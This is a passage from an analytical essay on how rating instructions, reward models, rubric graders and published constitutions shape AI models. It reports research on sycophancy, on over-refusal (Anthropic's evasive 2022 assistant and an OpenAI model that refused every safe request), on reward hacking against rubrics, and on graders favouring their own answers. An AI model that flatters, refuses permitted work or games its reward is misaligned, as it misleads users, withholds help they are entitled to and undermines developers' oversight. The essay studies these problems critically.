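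An instruction to reward accuracy could therefore produce an assistant that sounds sure of itself. Raters trying to follow the instruction would miss more of the mistakes in confident answers, and the reward model would learn to score confidence highly. Checking facts would weaken the link between confidence and high ratings, which is another reason to worry about short time limits.

OpenAI suspected the opposite effect, that InstructGPT learned to hedge because raters rewarded epistemic humility. Both effects are plausible, since raters have trouble judging whether an answer is right or whether its doubts are justified, and may rely on tone instead. The instructions can affect which tone they favour.

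OpenAI's results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch models repeating common misconceptions, show some sign of this. When the researchers told the largest models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, automatic scoring rated 82% of InstructGPT's answers as truthful but only 49% as both truthful and informative. GPT-3 scored 57% and 23%. InstructGPT did better on both measures, but many of its truthful answers were uninformative.

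Raters also tend to like answers that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic's crowdworkers. They used a language model to label each answer for features such as truthfulness, writing quality and agreement with the user's stated beliefs, then estimated how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. Agreement was among the best predictors. In a separate test, people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a user's misconception over a correct one.

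Anthropic had given its crowdworkers loose instructions and hadn't asked them to reward flattery. A stricter guide might have reduced the effect, but the study didn't test one. Comparisons also can't fully explain sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that training against a reward model increased some forms of flattery, but the model already flattered users before that training.

### The GPT-4o update

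In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed whatever they said. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

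A company can instruct its raters to put truth before comfort and check whether they do, but users who press thumbs-up have no such instructions. A user who has just heard that their business plan is brilliant may press the button because the answer pleased them, and that is a reasonable way to use it. The button records whether people liked an answer, which is useful to know, but it doesn't protect against answers that people like for bad reasons.

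The formula shows how a second reward can reverse the effect of the first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model flatters users in 10% of its answers and that the reward from raters is ln 2 lower for flattering answers than for others. With a β of 0.5, flattery falls to about 3%. If a reward from users that is ln 4 higher for flattering answers is added, the combined reward favours flattery by ln 2, and flattery rises to about 31% even though the raters' instructions and ratings haven't changed.

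OpenAI hasn't published the real weights, and it had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Its account is therefore a diagnosis by the people with the best access to the evidence, rather than the result of an experiment. It does show that good ratings alone weren't enough to catch the problem. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in trials with users, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, even though its published specification included an instruction not to be sycophantic.

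### Does the wording matter?

These mechanisms explain how instructions could shape an assistant, but not how much a particular wording matters. InstructGPT provides an accidental test, because OpenAI's rating instructions prioritized helpfulness in training but not in the final evaluation.

Putting helpfulness first in training didn't make the model less truthful. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Human evaluators also found small but significant improvements on TruthfulQA, except in the smallest model, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that automatic scoring overstated these gains.

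This makes sense if the more helpful answer is usually also the more truthful one. A summary with invented details, for example, is both inaccurate and unhelpful. This overlap would also help explain why raters who now put truth and harmlessness first still preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. The order of priorities should matter mainly when the criteria conflict.

OpenAI's tests of how politely the models continued a sentence include such a conflict, because the researchers sometimes told the models to be respectful and sometimes to be as biased and offensive as possible. An automatic tool then scored each continuation from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more toxic text. The average scores for the largest models were:

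| Instruction to the model | GPT-3 | After demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, about as toxic without an instruction, and much more toxic when asked to be offensive. The model trained only on demonstrations was less toxic than GPT-3 in all three conditions, so the jump to a toxicity score of 0.400 when asked to be offensive came during the later training, which included the comparisons. Raters who put helpfulness first would probably reward a model for doing what the user asked, and InstructGPT's behavior is consistent with that. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that they readily follow harmful requests.

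OpenAI never trained a version of InstructGPT on ratings that put harmlessness first, so nobody knows how it would have scored. Following instructions was the project's purpose, and the demonstrations and customers' prompts also encouraged it. A harmlessness-first model might have refused the offensive requests, or it might have behaved much like the original if few training prompts asked for anything offensive.

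In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a simpler task, labeling tweets for hate speech and offensive language. All five versions used the same definitions, examples and 3,000 tweets, and only the layout differed. One version put both questions on a single screen, two put them on separate screens in different orders, and the other two had people answer one question for all their tweets before starting on the other.

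People labeled 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when the questions about hate speech and offensive language were on one screen, but 33.5% when they first went through all the tweets looking only for hate speech. The share labeled as offensive language ranged from 51.6% to 59.0% across versions of the task. The researchers then trained a separate set of BERT models, small language models that sorted tweets into categories, on the labels from each version. The models differed in accuracy and in which tweets they labeled as offensive or hateful. The single-screen version produced the least accurate models for offensive language.

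If layout alone can do this, the wording of a rule probably has an effect too. Still, the differences in accuracy were small, with averages from 77% to 80% for offensive language across all the test data. The models also predicted labels from their own version of the task no better than labels from other versions, although one might expect them to do better if each had absorbed its version's peculiarities. No two groups had the same layout, so the experiment can't show how much the models would have disagreed anyway because different people had labeled the tweets.

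*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that comes closer to testing wording. People compared short paths that a vehicle took across a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and won 50 for reaching its destination. One group was asked which path they preferred, a second which had "better immediate outcomes", and a third which reflected "better decision-making". The questions can have different answers, since a path may collect a coin while heading away from the destination.

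The question about immediate outcomes caused a small but statistically significant shift in people's choices towards the points earned on the path itself. The question about decision-making had a smaller effect that could have been chance. Reward models trained on either group's choices led to near-optimal driving more often than one trained on the choices of people asked the neutral question. Each group had only nine people, and a grid with a known scoring system is very different from a conversation, so the result is only modest evidence about chatbots.

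In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question designed to encourage one way of judging paths significantly encouraged a different one. When the researchers trained people in the intended method instead of rewording the question, people followed it much more closely, but for one of the two methods the resulting reward model did worse than the one based on untrained people's judgments. The researchers attribute this to a technical problem with learning rewards from that method. Raters can apparently do exactly what the instructions ask and still produce worse training data.

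For chatbot answers, the nearest test is in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which had the same people label three similar sets of comparisons with different amounts of help. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points. When they also saw guidelines and a description of the task, including how objective and controversial it was and what a good answer should have, the improvement was 1.1 points. Written guidance seems to help, but the labelers received the guidelines and the task description together, so we can't tell how much of the extra 0.7 points came from the guidelines.

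Other choices in the design of a rating task may matter as much as the wording of its instructions. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and trained several models on them in different ways. Keeping raters' disagreements in the data reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority's rating, and a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than a yes-or-no scale. If a company rewrote its guide and switched to a five-point scale at the same time, it couldn't tell which change had improved its assistant.

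Comparing existing datasets runs into the same difficulty. The raters for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) were told to rely solely on their own opinions and personal preferences. A model trained on their choices could differ from one trained on choices made under a strict guide because of the instructions, but also because the raters lived in five countries or because the prompts and answers were different.

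No published experiment seems to have changed only the wording of the instructions for rating chatbot answers and then measured the effect on a trained assistant. To do this, researchers could write two guides that differ in a single clause, such as whether raters should mark down answers containing "it's important to remember". They would assign raters to the guides at random and give both groups the same prompts, pairs of answers, training, pay and time. They would then train a reward model and an assistant on each set of ratings, from the same starting model and with the same settings. *AIR* (2025) changes other parts of preference data one at a time, but uses AI models instead of human raters.

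The researchers would also need a third group that uses the first guide. Comparing the two assistants trained under that guide would show how much variation comes from the particular raters and from chance in training. Repeating the training several times would help separate these two sources. A difference between assistants trained under different guides would be good evidence that the clause mattered only if it were larger than this variation.

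Finally, they should measure the effect on the raters, the reward model and the assistant separately. If raters follow the clause but the assistant keeps using the phrase, the problem is in training. If the phrase disappears and the assistant also stops disagreeing with people, the reward model has probably learned to penalize something correlated with the phrase. For the raters, about 80 independent comparisons per group would usually be enough to distinguish 60% compliance from 80%. Training the assistants costs more, but a small open model would do for a first attempt.

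## When a model applies the written criteria instead of a person

A new rule for human raters affects the assistant slowly, because raters must first apply it in many ratings that then train a reward model. An AI grader removes most of that delay. The developer gives a language model the user's prompt, an answer and a written criterion, and converts the model's output into a reward while the assistant is training.

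### From criterion to reward

A developer might write three criteria for the chemotherapy patient's question about ginger tea and give each a weight. The grader receives them one at a time, with the question and the longer of the two answers, and replies yes or no:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Gives an amount of ginger and a simmering time | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Makes no false statements | 3 | No | 0 |
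| Suggests asking the cancer team about ginger | 2 | No | 0 |

A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. The reward is the weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the weight of all the criteria:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

Here w is a criterion's weight and c is the verdict on it. The longer answer gets 5/10, or 0.5. The shorter answer is accurate but gives no amount or time, so it gets 0.3. If the developer raises the weight of accuracy from 3 to 6, the longer answer gets 0.38 and the shorter one 0.46, so training will favour the shorter one. The weights serve the same purpose as OpenAI's 2022 rule about which criterion comes first.

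The developer can also replace the yes-or-no verdict with the probability that the grader assigns to "yes". With probabilities of 0.98, 0.20 and 0.05, the longer answer would get 0.56. The developer can instead give the grader the whole rubric at once and ask for a single mark from 1 to 10, which lets the grader decide how to weigh the criteria.

In reinforcement learning, the grader's scores then replace the reward model's. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Rubrics as Rewards*, with 16 answers per prompt and an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric. If the grader checks each criterion separately, it gives about 120 verdicts per prompt and 2.4 million for 20,000 prompts, far more than a company could reasonably ask people to give.

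### Anthropic's first constitution

Anthropic's researchers at first replaced human raters with a model only for harmlessness comparisons. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) still used human comparisons for helpfulness. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and used them in two stages.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered harmful requests, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then told it to point out what was harmful in each answer and rewrite the answer to remove the harmful content. They did this four times per prompt, picking a principle at random each time, and trained a new model to imitate the rewritten answers.

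In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model received both answers and a question based on one of the principles, such as which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The probabilities it assigned to the two answers were used as the comparison. The researchers combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and used them to train a reward model. The reward model did not receive the principles, just as reward models trained on human ratings do not receive the raters' instructions.

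One aim of constitutional AI was to get rid of evasive answers. Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects because, according to Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers when judging harmlessness. Crowdworkers who compared the finished models preferred the constitutional model to models trained on human harmlessness ratings.

That comparison wasn't quite fair to the human ratings. The earlier crowdworkers had judged only which answer was more harmful. For the new tests, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Models trained on the earlier ratings therefore scored lower for being evasive, which the earlier instructions had probably encouraged. Better instructions for the original raters might have closed some of the gap, but nobody tested that.

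Too much training on the AI comparisons also made the model harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or led it to add stock reassurance that the user was valued and cared for. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve, although the researchers judged this informally.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Principles such as "choose the less harmful answer" leave the grader to decide what counts as harmful. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, argued that OpenAI needed much more detailed policies on what to refuse and in what style.

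OpenAI had also had trouble with human raters, who may fall back on their own preferences when safety instructions are imprecise. In one experiment, some raters favoured answers that gave people considering self-harm a US suicide hotline number, which is no help to someone in another country. Fixing such problems often means relabelling old data or collecting more, which is slow and expensive.

Mu and colleagues broke the policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as whether it contains a short apology or judgmental language. They had found that language models judge narrow questions like these more accurately than they rate an answer against a long policy. Rules then set out which combinations are best for each kind of request. For instance, a request for criminal advice should get a brief apology and a plain refusal, while someone who wants to hurt themselves should get an apology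 that acknowledges their feelings.

The grader's verdicts go directly into the reward, on top of a score from an ordinary reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Most of the φ's are the grader's probabilities that the statements are true, and the rest are probabilities for whole classes of answer, such as "ideal". The w's are weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the helpfulness model scores a preachy refusal 2.0 and a plain one 1.5, and that the statement "contains judgmental language" has a weight of −3. If the grader's probability for that statement is 0.95 for the preachy refusal and 0.02 for the plain one, the totals are −0.85 and 1.44, so the plain refusal scores higher. The researchers fitted the weights to artificial examples, penalising any pair in which the better answer's total didn't exceed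 the other's by at least 1. The fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

They compared the result with a model trained on human safety ratings, for which experienced raters had scored four answers per prompt from 1 to 7 under detailed guidelines. Researchers on the team then judged answers from each model without seeing which was which:

| Safety training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
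|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it is low if either is low. The rule-based model had the best F1, but the model trained on human ratings was safer. Even the model with no safety training had a higher F1 than the human-rated model, because F1 gives refusing a harmless request the same weight as answering a dangerous one. The difference in safety was larger on a public set of unsafe prompts, where OpenAI's automatic check found no disallowed content in 99.8% of answers from the human-rated model, 96.0% from the rule-based model and 69.3% from the model without safety training. A developer mainly worried about dangerous answers could reasonably choose the human ratings.

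The human-rated model in the table was a second attempt. The first refused every safe request in the test set. OpenAI had told raters to collect varied answers to each prompt, but hadn't told them how often to include a refusal to a harmless request. Only a third of the data for safe prompts contained a refusal with a low mark, so the reward model didn't learn to penalise such refusals. These ratings made up about 1% of the reward model's training data. The researchers had to insert refusals by hand and train again.

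That failure is some of the best evidence that a gap in rating instructions can change a model's disposition. It also limits the comparison between people and graders. The grader scored each new answer as the assistant produced it, so it could penalise a needless refusal immediately, while the raters' judgements reached the assistant only through a reward model. The rule-based model may have done better because the grader applied the policy more accurately, because the reward was more direct, or both.

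### Rubrics written by experts

OpenAI's rules covered broad kinds of request, but many newer rubrics apply to a single question. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, has 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, according to Gunjal and colleagues. A grader checks an answer against each criterion. Most criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria, such as one on emergency referrals, apply to many.

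*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's criteria to grade 3,474 of the AI summaries that Google shows above search results. Half of the summaries had at least 12 criteria, and one had 48. About 30% of the criteria described something the answer should avoid.

HealthBench is a test, but a developer can also train on rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues, who work at Scale AI, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, in several ways on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others:

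| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---:|
| Overall mark from a grader | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |
| Clinicians' rubrics | 34.8% |

Model-written rubrics did about as well as the clinicians' when the model had a good answer to work from. Rubrics written without one barely beat a grader that compared answers with a reference, although the paper reports the improvement as significant. Expert knowledge evidently helps, but experts may be able to supply it by approving one good answer per question instead of writing a dozen criteria.

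Weighting the criteria did not improve results in a related experiment. Rubrics that labeled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall scored 37.2%, and rubrics without the labels scored 38.8%. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, worked worse than criteria written for each question.

The main experiments used GPT-4o mini as the grader in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning what that grader tends to pass. But in an experiment on science, training with rubrics improved results on multiple-choice questions by up to 7% in relative terms compared with training on overall marks. Those questions have fixed correct answers, so that improvement can't come from learning what the grader tends to pass.

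More training on a rubric can make answers worse. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracked a measure of quality that was not used in training. That measure rose and then fell, while the rubric score kept improving. An assistant trained on the three ginger criteria might learn to meet all of them and then add a page of pointless storage tips, since no criterion penalises padding. Graders also tend to reward flattery and self-praise in answers.

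A better grader solves only part of this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models trained with strong graders won on the rubric but lost to their own starting models when similar graders compared the answers without a rubric. The closest result was on science questions, where the trained model won 37.6% of those comparisons. The graders in both tests were AI models, so people might have judged differently. Still, an answer can meet every listed criterion and be less precise, relevant or concise than it was before training. *Rubric Dropout* suggests leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to score well with a template.

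### What developers say about their specifications

A developer can also use its model specification in training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that OpenAI is training its models to align to the document's principles, but that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" them. It adds that the public version may omit some details but is consistent with the behaviour OpenAI intends. These statements describe the company's aim without explaining whether the principles reach the model through raters, graders or demonstrations.

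Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 and has Claude use it to produce training data: material that helps a model learn the constitution, conversations to which it might apply, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers, like those that human raters make. *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude, with which all other guidance and training should be consistent. On that principle, any instructions for Claude's human raters should be consistent with it too.

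Some outside evidence suggests that a version of the text was in the training data. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that wasn't in its system prompt. A model that had learned only from ratings could not have recited the instructions behind them, and Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed that the company had used the document in training.

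The new constitution also moves away from the standalone principles Anthropic used before. It gives reasons for its guidance, because Anthropic believes training on a narrow, unexplained rule can have broad effects. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when someone discusses emotional topics. A model that follows this rule even when it doesn't serve the person might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping.

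OpenAI's rule-based rewards instead use small statements that a grader can check. The constitution concedes that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, and it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. Each approach suits different parts of an answer. A grader can easily check whether a refusal contains an insult, but one yes-or-no question can't cover everything that determines whether a particular person would benefit from seeing a therapist. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe, which is why outsiders test the models against them.

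### Graders compared with raters

Time pressure doesn't affect a model grader, and with fixed settings it will usually give the same answer the same verdict, but it can still be consistently wrong. On examples the researchers labeled themselves, Mu and colleagues' largest grader was right about 93.6% of the time, while their smallest did worse than a coin toss, at 43.8%.

Medical criteria are harder to apply. On 52 HealthBench conversations, *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reports an agreement score of 0.728 between physicians, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.667 to 0.674 between AI graders and physicians. The score weights met and missed criteria equally. The AI graders were therefore slightly worse than a second physician at matching a physician's judgments, but the sample is small.

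The choice of grader also affects scores. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of medical answers in Chinese, compared GPT-5.1 with a grader fitted to physicians' judgements. GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met for each of the 11 models tested, but the two graders ranked the models in a similar, though not identical, order. A company that switches to a stricter grader could therefore see its scores fall even if the assistant and the rubric stay the same.

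Coyne notes that model graders are much cheaper than human raters and easier to use at scale. Early studies found that training on graders' judgements works about as well as training on human ratings, or better. OpenAI's researchers labeled only 518 answers to tune their grader. A model they trained on the same number of human-rated answers did slightly worse on both safety and needless refusals than the one trained with the grader.

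Revising the rules is also faster. If OpenAI wants hotline numbers to match the user's country, it can add a statement saying so, check the grader on some examples and rescore every answer. With human raters, it would have to explain the change to them and perhaps discard old ratings. In both cases, someone has to notice the problem first, and the company has to retrain the assistant afterwards.

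Human raters' random mistakes partly cancel out, but a single model grader may repeat the same mistake millions of times. If the assistant and the grader come from the same family of models, both may have learned, for example, the false claim that ginger comes from South America, and the grader will accept it.

Model graders also favour their own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested graders on criteria that a program can check. When an answer failed a criterion, a grader could be more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if the answer was its own. On HealthBench, this bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Using several graders reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

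Better criteria may not do much to reduce graders' bias towards their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another study of medical answers, seven of eight graders still favoured their own answers without a rubric, so the wording of the criteria probably wasn't the cause. The graders favoured answers from related models about as much as their own. Naming the writer of each answer made the bias slightly smaller, so hiding the names wouldn't solve the problem.

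A rater can also object to a bad rule. Suppose a developer writes that an answer about suicide must include a hotline number. A rater in Nairobi might point out that an American number is useless there. A model grader that only has to check for a number will pass the answer, and training will produce more answers like it.

Raters often have little power to object, since they can lose work for disagreeing with a gold label. A company that ignores its raters loses less by replacing them with a model. It could also ask the model to flag rules that seem to give bad results, and a capable model would probably catch some. But someone would have to read the flags, and a model that helped write the rubric might miss its faults. Bai and colleagues warned in 2022 that needing less human feedback makes it easier to release systems that people haven't properly tested and observed.

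### The work left to people

People still decide the criteria. Usually they work for the developer, although Coyne also describes a version of Constitutional AI in which a representative outside group chooses the principles. Clinicians wrote HealthBench's criteria. For Anthropic's 2022 project, people also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts and made all the helpfulness comparisons.

Physicians also help check the model graders. For HealthBench, they gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 model answers, and researchers can compare these verdicts with a grader's. Two physicians did the same for *JHealthBench-L*, an adaptation of HealthBench for Japan. They agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.51 on 911 items, so the project had to settle their disagreements to get a gold label for each item.

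Raters also still judge qualities that are hard to put into a checklist. OpenAI's Lily contractors, for example, judge the warmth of ChatGPT's replies. Mu and colleagues expected rules to work less well for something like a good essay. They suggested using rules for specific requirements, such as avoiding slang, and human preferences for overall coherence.

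## Who sets the instructions and who answers for them

Ouyang and colleagues were unusually direct in writing that, when they trained InstructGPT, they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and so indirectly to OpenAI's. They had written the instructions and answered the raters' questions about hard cases.

They also listed other people who had influenced the result. The raters were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Customers supplied most of the prompts for the comparisons. For much of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that it had started with its own employees, so the customers tended to come from the company's own network. Customers may also want things their users don't, such as an assistant that keeps people on a business's platform as long as possible.

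Ouyang and colleagues didn't claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. They thought no one could train a single system that suits everyone, or makes trade-offs everyone would endorse. They suggested training models that different groups could adapt to their own values, but noted that a model adapted to one group might still affect people outside it.

### Three accounts of a rater's job

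In his paper on the annotation of human feedback, Coyne argues that companies rarely say what raters' judgements are for. He describes three possibilities, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. Suppose a chatbot writes a joke about a politician, and 60 of 100 raters find it acceptable while 40 find it offensive.

If the designers use raters only because they don't have time to judge every joke themselves, each rater should try to guess what the designers would say about the joke. The designers can then overrule whichever group disagrees with them, whether that is the 40 who found the joke offensive or the 60 who found it fine.

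If the raters provide evidence, they tell the designers something the designers don't already know, such as whether a dose is correct or what a community thinks. For the joke, the finding is the 60 to 40 split. Designers who ignored it would lose information, although they could still decide to allow the joke or ban it.

If the raters have authority, their verdict decides the matter even if the designers think it is wrong, because the raters fairly represent the people the chatbot will affect. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". He doesn't think a lone rater has this authority. The group has to be random or representative, and the company probably has to agree to be bound by its verdict.

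A company would run the same rating project quite differently under each account:

| Raters' role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Gold labels and agreement | One verdict, with disagreement treated as error |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement | Usually one verdict |
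| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | The share of raters on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Whatever is fair, perhaps a majority vote |

Röttger and colleagues distinguish prescriptive from descriptive instructions by whether raters should use their own opinions. Coyne also asks whether the company must act on those opinions. Two companies could give raters the same descriptive instructions, but one could treat the results as a survey and the other as a binding vote.

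A company that mixes the roles may defeat its own purpose. If it recruits a representative sample of raters and then drops everyone who fails a check against its gold labels, it will be left with people who agree with it. Coyne calls the combination of authority and extension "flatly inconsistent" for this reason. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because the court chose the jurors at random and because the jurors are likely to be right.

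Coyne classes InstructGPT as mainly extension and Anthropic's 2022 project as mainly evidence, but neither project was entirely consistent. OpenAI asked applicants which groups' sensitivities they could recognise, which makes sense if it wanted knowledge that its researchers lacked. Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" themselves but discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel, which mixed the researchers' judgements with the workers' own. Coyne allows that these discussions may have been necessary to run the project.

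He also thinks confusion about the role may partly explain why raters agree so little. OpenAI told its raters to make sure answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but didn't specify whose idea of harm to use. One rater might reject the joke because OpenAI would dislike it, another might accept it because she found it funny, and a third might guess how most readers would react. This explanation is plausible, but Coyne doesn't test it. A company could do so cheaply by giving three groups of raters the same jokes and asking each group a different question from the table.

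Coyne recommends different roles for different questions. Designers can decide whether the assistant sounds excited or neutral, because it's their product and their reputation. Raters who know about medicine should judge a dose, and the community's views should settle whether a word is offensive. He favours authority for political controversies, such as whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. The election has a factual winner, but he thinks deciding to refuse raises questions of democratic legitimacy, so the public should have a say.

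Coyne would run a separate rating process for each kind of question. Someone then has to decide how much weight each process gets when their results conflict, and Coyne replies that a company can apply his three accounts to that question too. That is fair, but it doesn't settle how a developer should handle the case of the chemotherapy patient's ginger tea.

His view of tone is the least convincing part. OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update because the model was flattering users, which is a matter of tone. A company can reasonably choose how many emojis its assistant uses, but it has a weaker claim to decide alone how warmly the assistant should respond to someone who believes his neighbours are talking to him through the radio.

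### Moving the blame to raters

If raters provide evidence or hold authority, a company can defend a bad result by saying it had good reason to trust them. Coyne worries about companies that use this defence even though they kept control of the process. They might call their raters experts or representatives of the public while choosing people who agree with them and overruling the rest. Some of the responsibility then appears to pass to the raters, although the designers still have most of it. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", a term adapted from other philosophers.

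Anthropic's researchers attributed the evasiveness of the company's 2022 assistant to what crowdworkers had rewarded. This presumably describes the ratings correctly, but Anthropic had designed the task, in which the workers only picked the more harmful of two answers. A refusal is seldom the more harmful one, so it would usually count as the better answer, however useless it was, and the workers had no way to object.

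Anthropic also controlled most of the other choices in Coyne's table, including whom to select and how to combine the ratings. The workers controlled only what "harmful" meant in each comparison. Most of the responsibility for the evasive assistant therefore belongs to the people who designed the task.

Still, the case is a weak example of laundering. The researchers had published how they chose the workers and what they asked them, so readers could work out where the problem came from. They also changed their own method instead of blaming or replacing the workers. If a company said only that its raters had preferred the evasive answers, its claim would be much harder to check.

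The extension account rules out this excuse, because if raters are only supposed to copy the designers' judgement, the designers are responsible for what the raters copy. Coyne counts this as a reason to use that account for some decisions, since otherwise nobody may answer for the harm.

### Should a small group write the rules?

Developers usually write the instructions themselves. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose changes to its specification, and that dozens of people have written parts of it. Staff from several departments approve the final version. The contributors are still a very small group compared with the people who use ChatGPT.

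One argument for having a small group set the instructions is consistency. Most people would probably agree that an assistant should answer questions about how the world works and shouldn't help burglars, but these principles can conflict, as when a stranger asks how people break into office buildings. A small group can settle such conflicts together and make sure that new rules don't contradict old ones. OpenAI has found that its staff can often agree once they write down the trade-off precisely.

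A small group can also act quickly. OpenAI tries to keep its specification no more than about three months ahead of what its models do. When raters started rewarding answers that gave a US suicide hotline number to people in other countries, someone could have corrected the instructions the same day. A survey of the public would have taken weeks and probably reached the same conclusion.

The last argument is that everyone knows whom to blame. If OpenAI writes a rule that hurts someone, it can't plausibly say that the public asked for it. But in its account, OpenAI names departments, not the people who approved a particular rule. The company's name is probably enough for a user seeking compensation, but a user who wants to know why the rule exists may find only a published rationale.

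These advantages depend on how well the group works. A single company can also write inconsistent rules, as one Project Lily contractor complained.

One argument against letting a small group decide is that people who live in the same area, work for the same employer and use the product in the same way can easily overlook what it does to everyone else. Coyne adds that people are often best placed to recognise harms that affect them, and that leaving the decision to a few designers risks elitism and paternalism.

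The authors also work for a company that needs money and permission to operate. OpenAI's specification has three goals: to give developers and users useful models, to prevent serious harm, and to "maintain OpenAI's license to operate". The third is understandable for a business, but it may sometimes favour a rule that protects the company over one that serves the user. OpenAI also promises not to optimise answers for revenue, or for time on its site that doesn't benefit users. Outsiders can hold the company to that promise only if they can see whether its instructions and training keep to it. Governments can also apply pressure, and reports of changes to Apple's and xAI's instructions have made that worry more concrete.

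Finally, neither raters nor users can appeal to an independent body. A rater who disputes a gold label may lose work. Users can send OpenAI feedback, and the company reports that many changes to its specification have come from the public, but the company that wrote the rule still decides whether a complaint succeeds.

OpenAI replies that a published specification gives people something definite to criticise and lets them tell whether a strange answer is a fault or what the company intended. If the model were told only to be helpful and safe, it would decide what to refuse, and nobody could debate where the boundary lay. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) similarly argues that the public can understand and discuss constitutions more easily than crowdworkers' "opaque choices".

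This is a good argument for publishing the rules but a less persuasive defence of who writes them, because a company can publish its rules and listen to every criticism without changing anything.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an outside organisation, recruited 1,002 US adults to write principles for an AI chatbot and told them the result would be rules for training it (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). Participants voted to agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements about how the chatbot should behave. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements for others to vote on.

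The researchers started with 21 statements, seven of them inspired by the constitution that Anthropic was using for Claude. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant or too badly worded to understand, which left 275.

They didn't simply keep the most popular ones. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' estimated rates of agreement:

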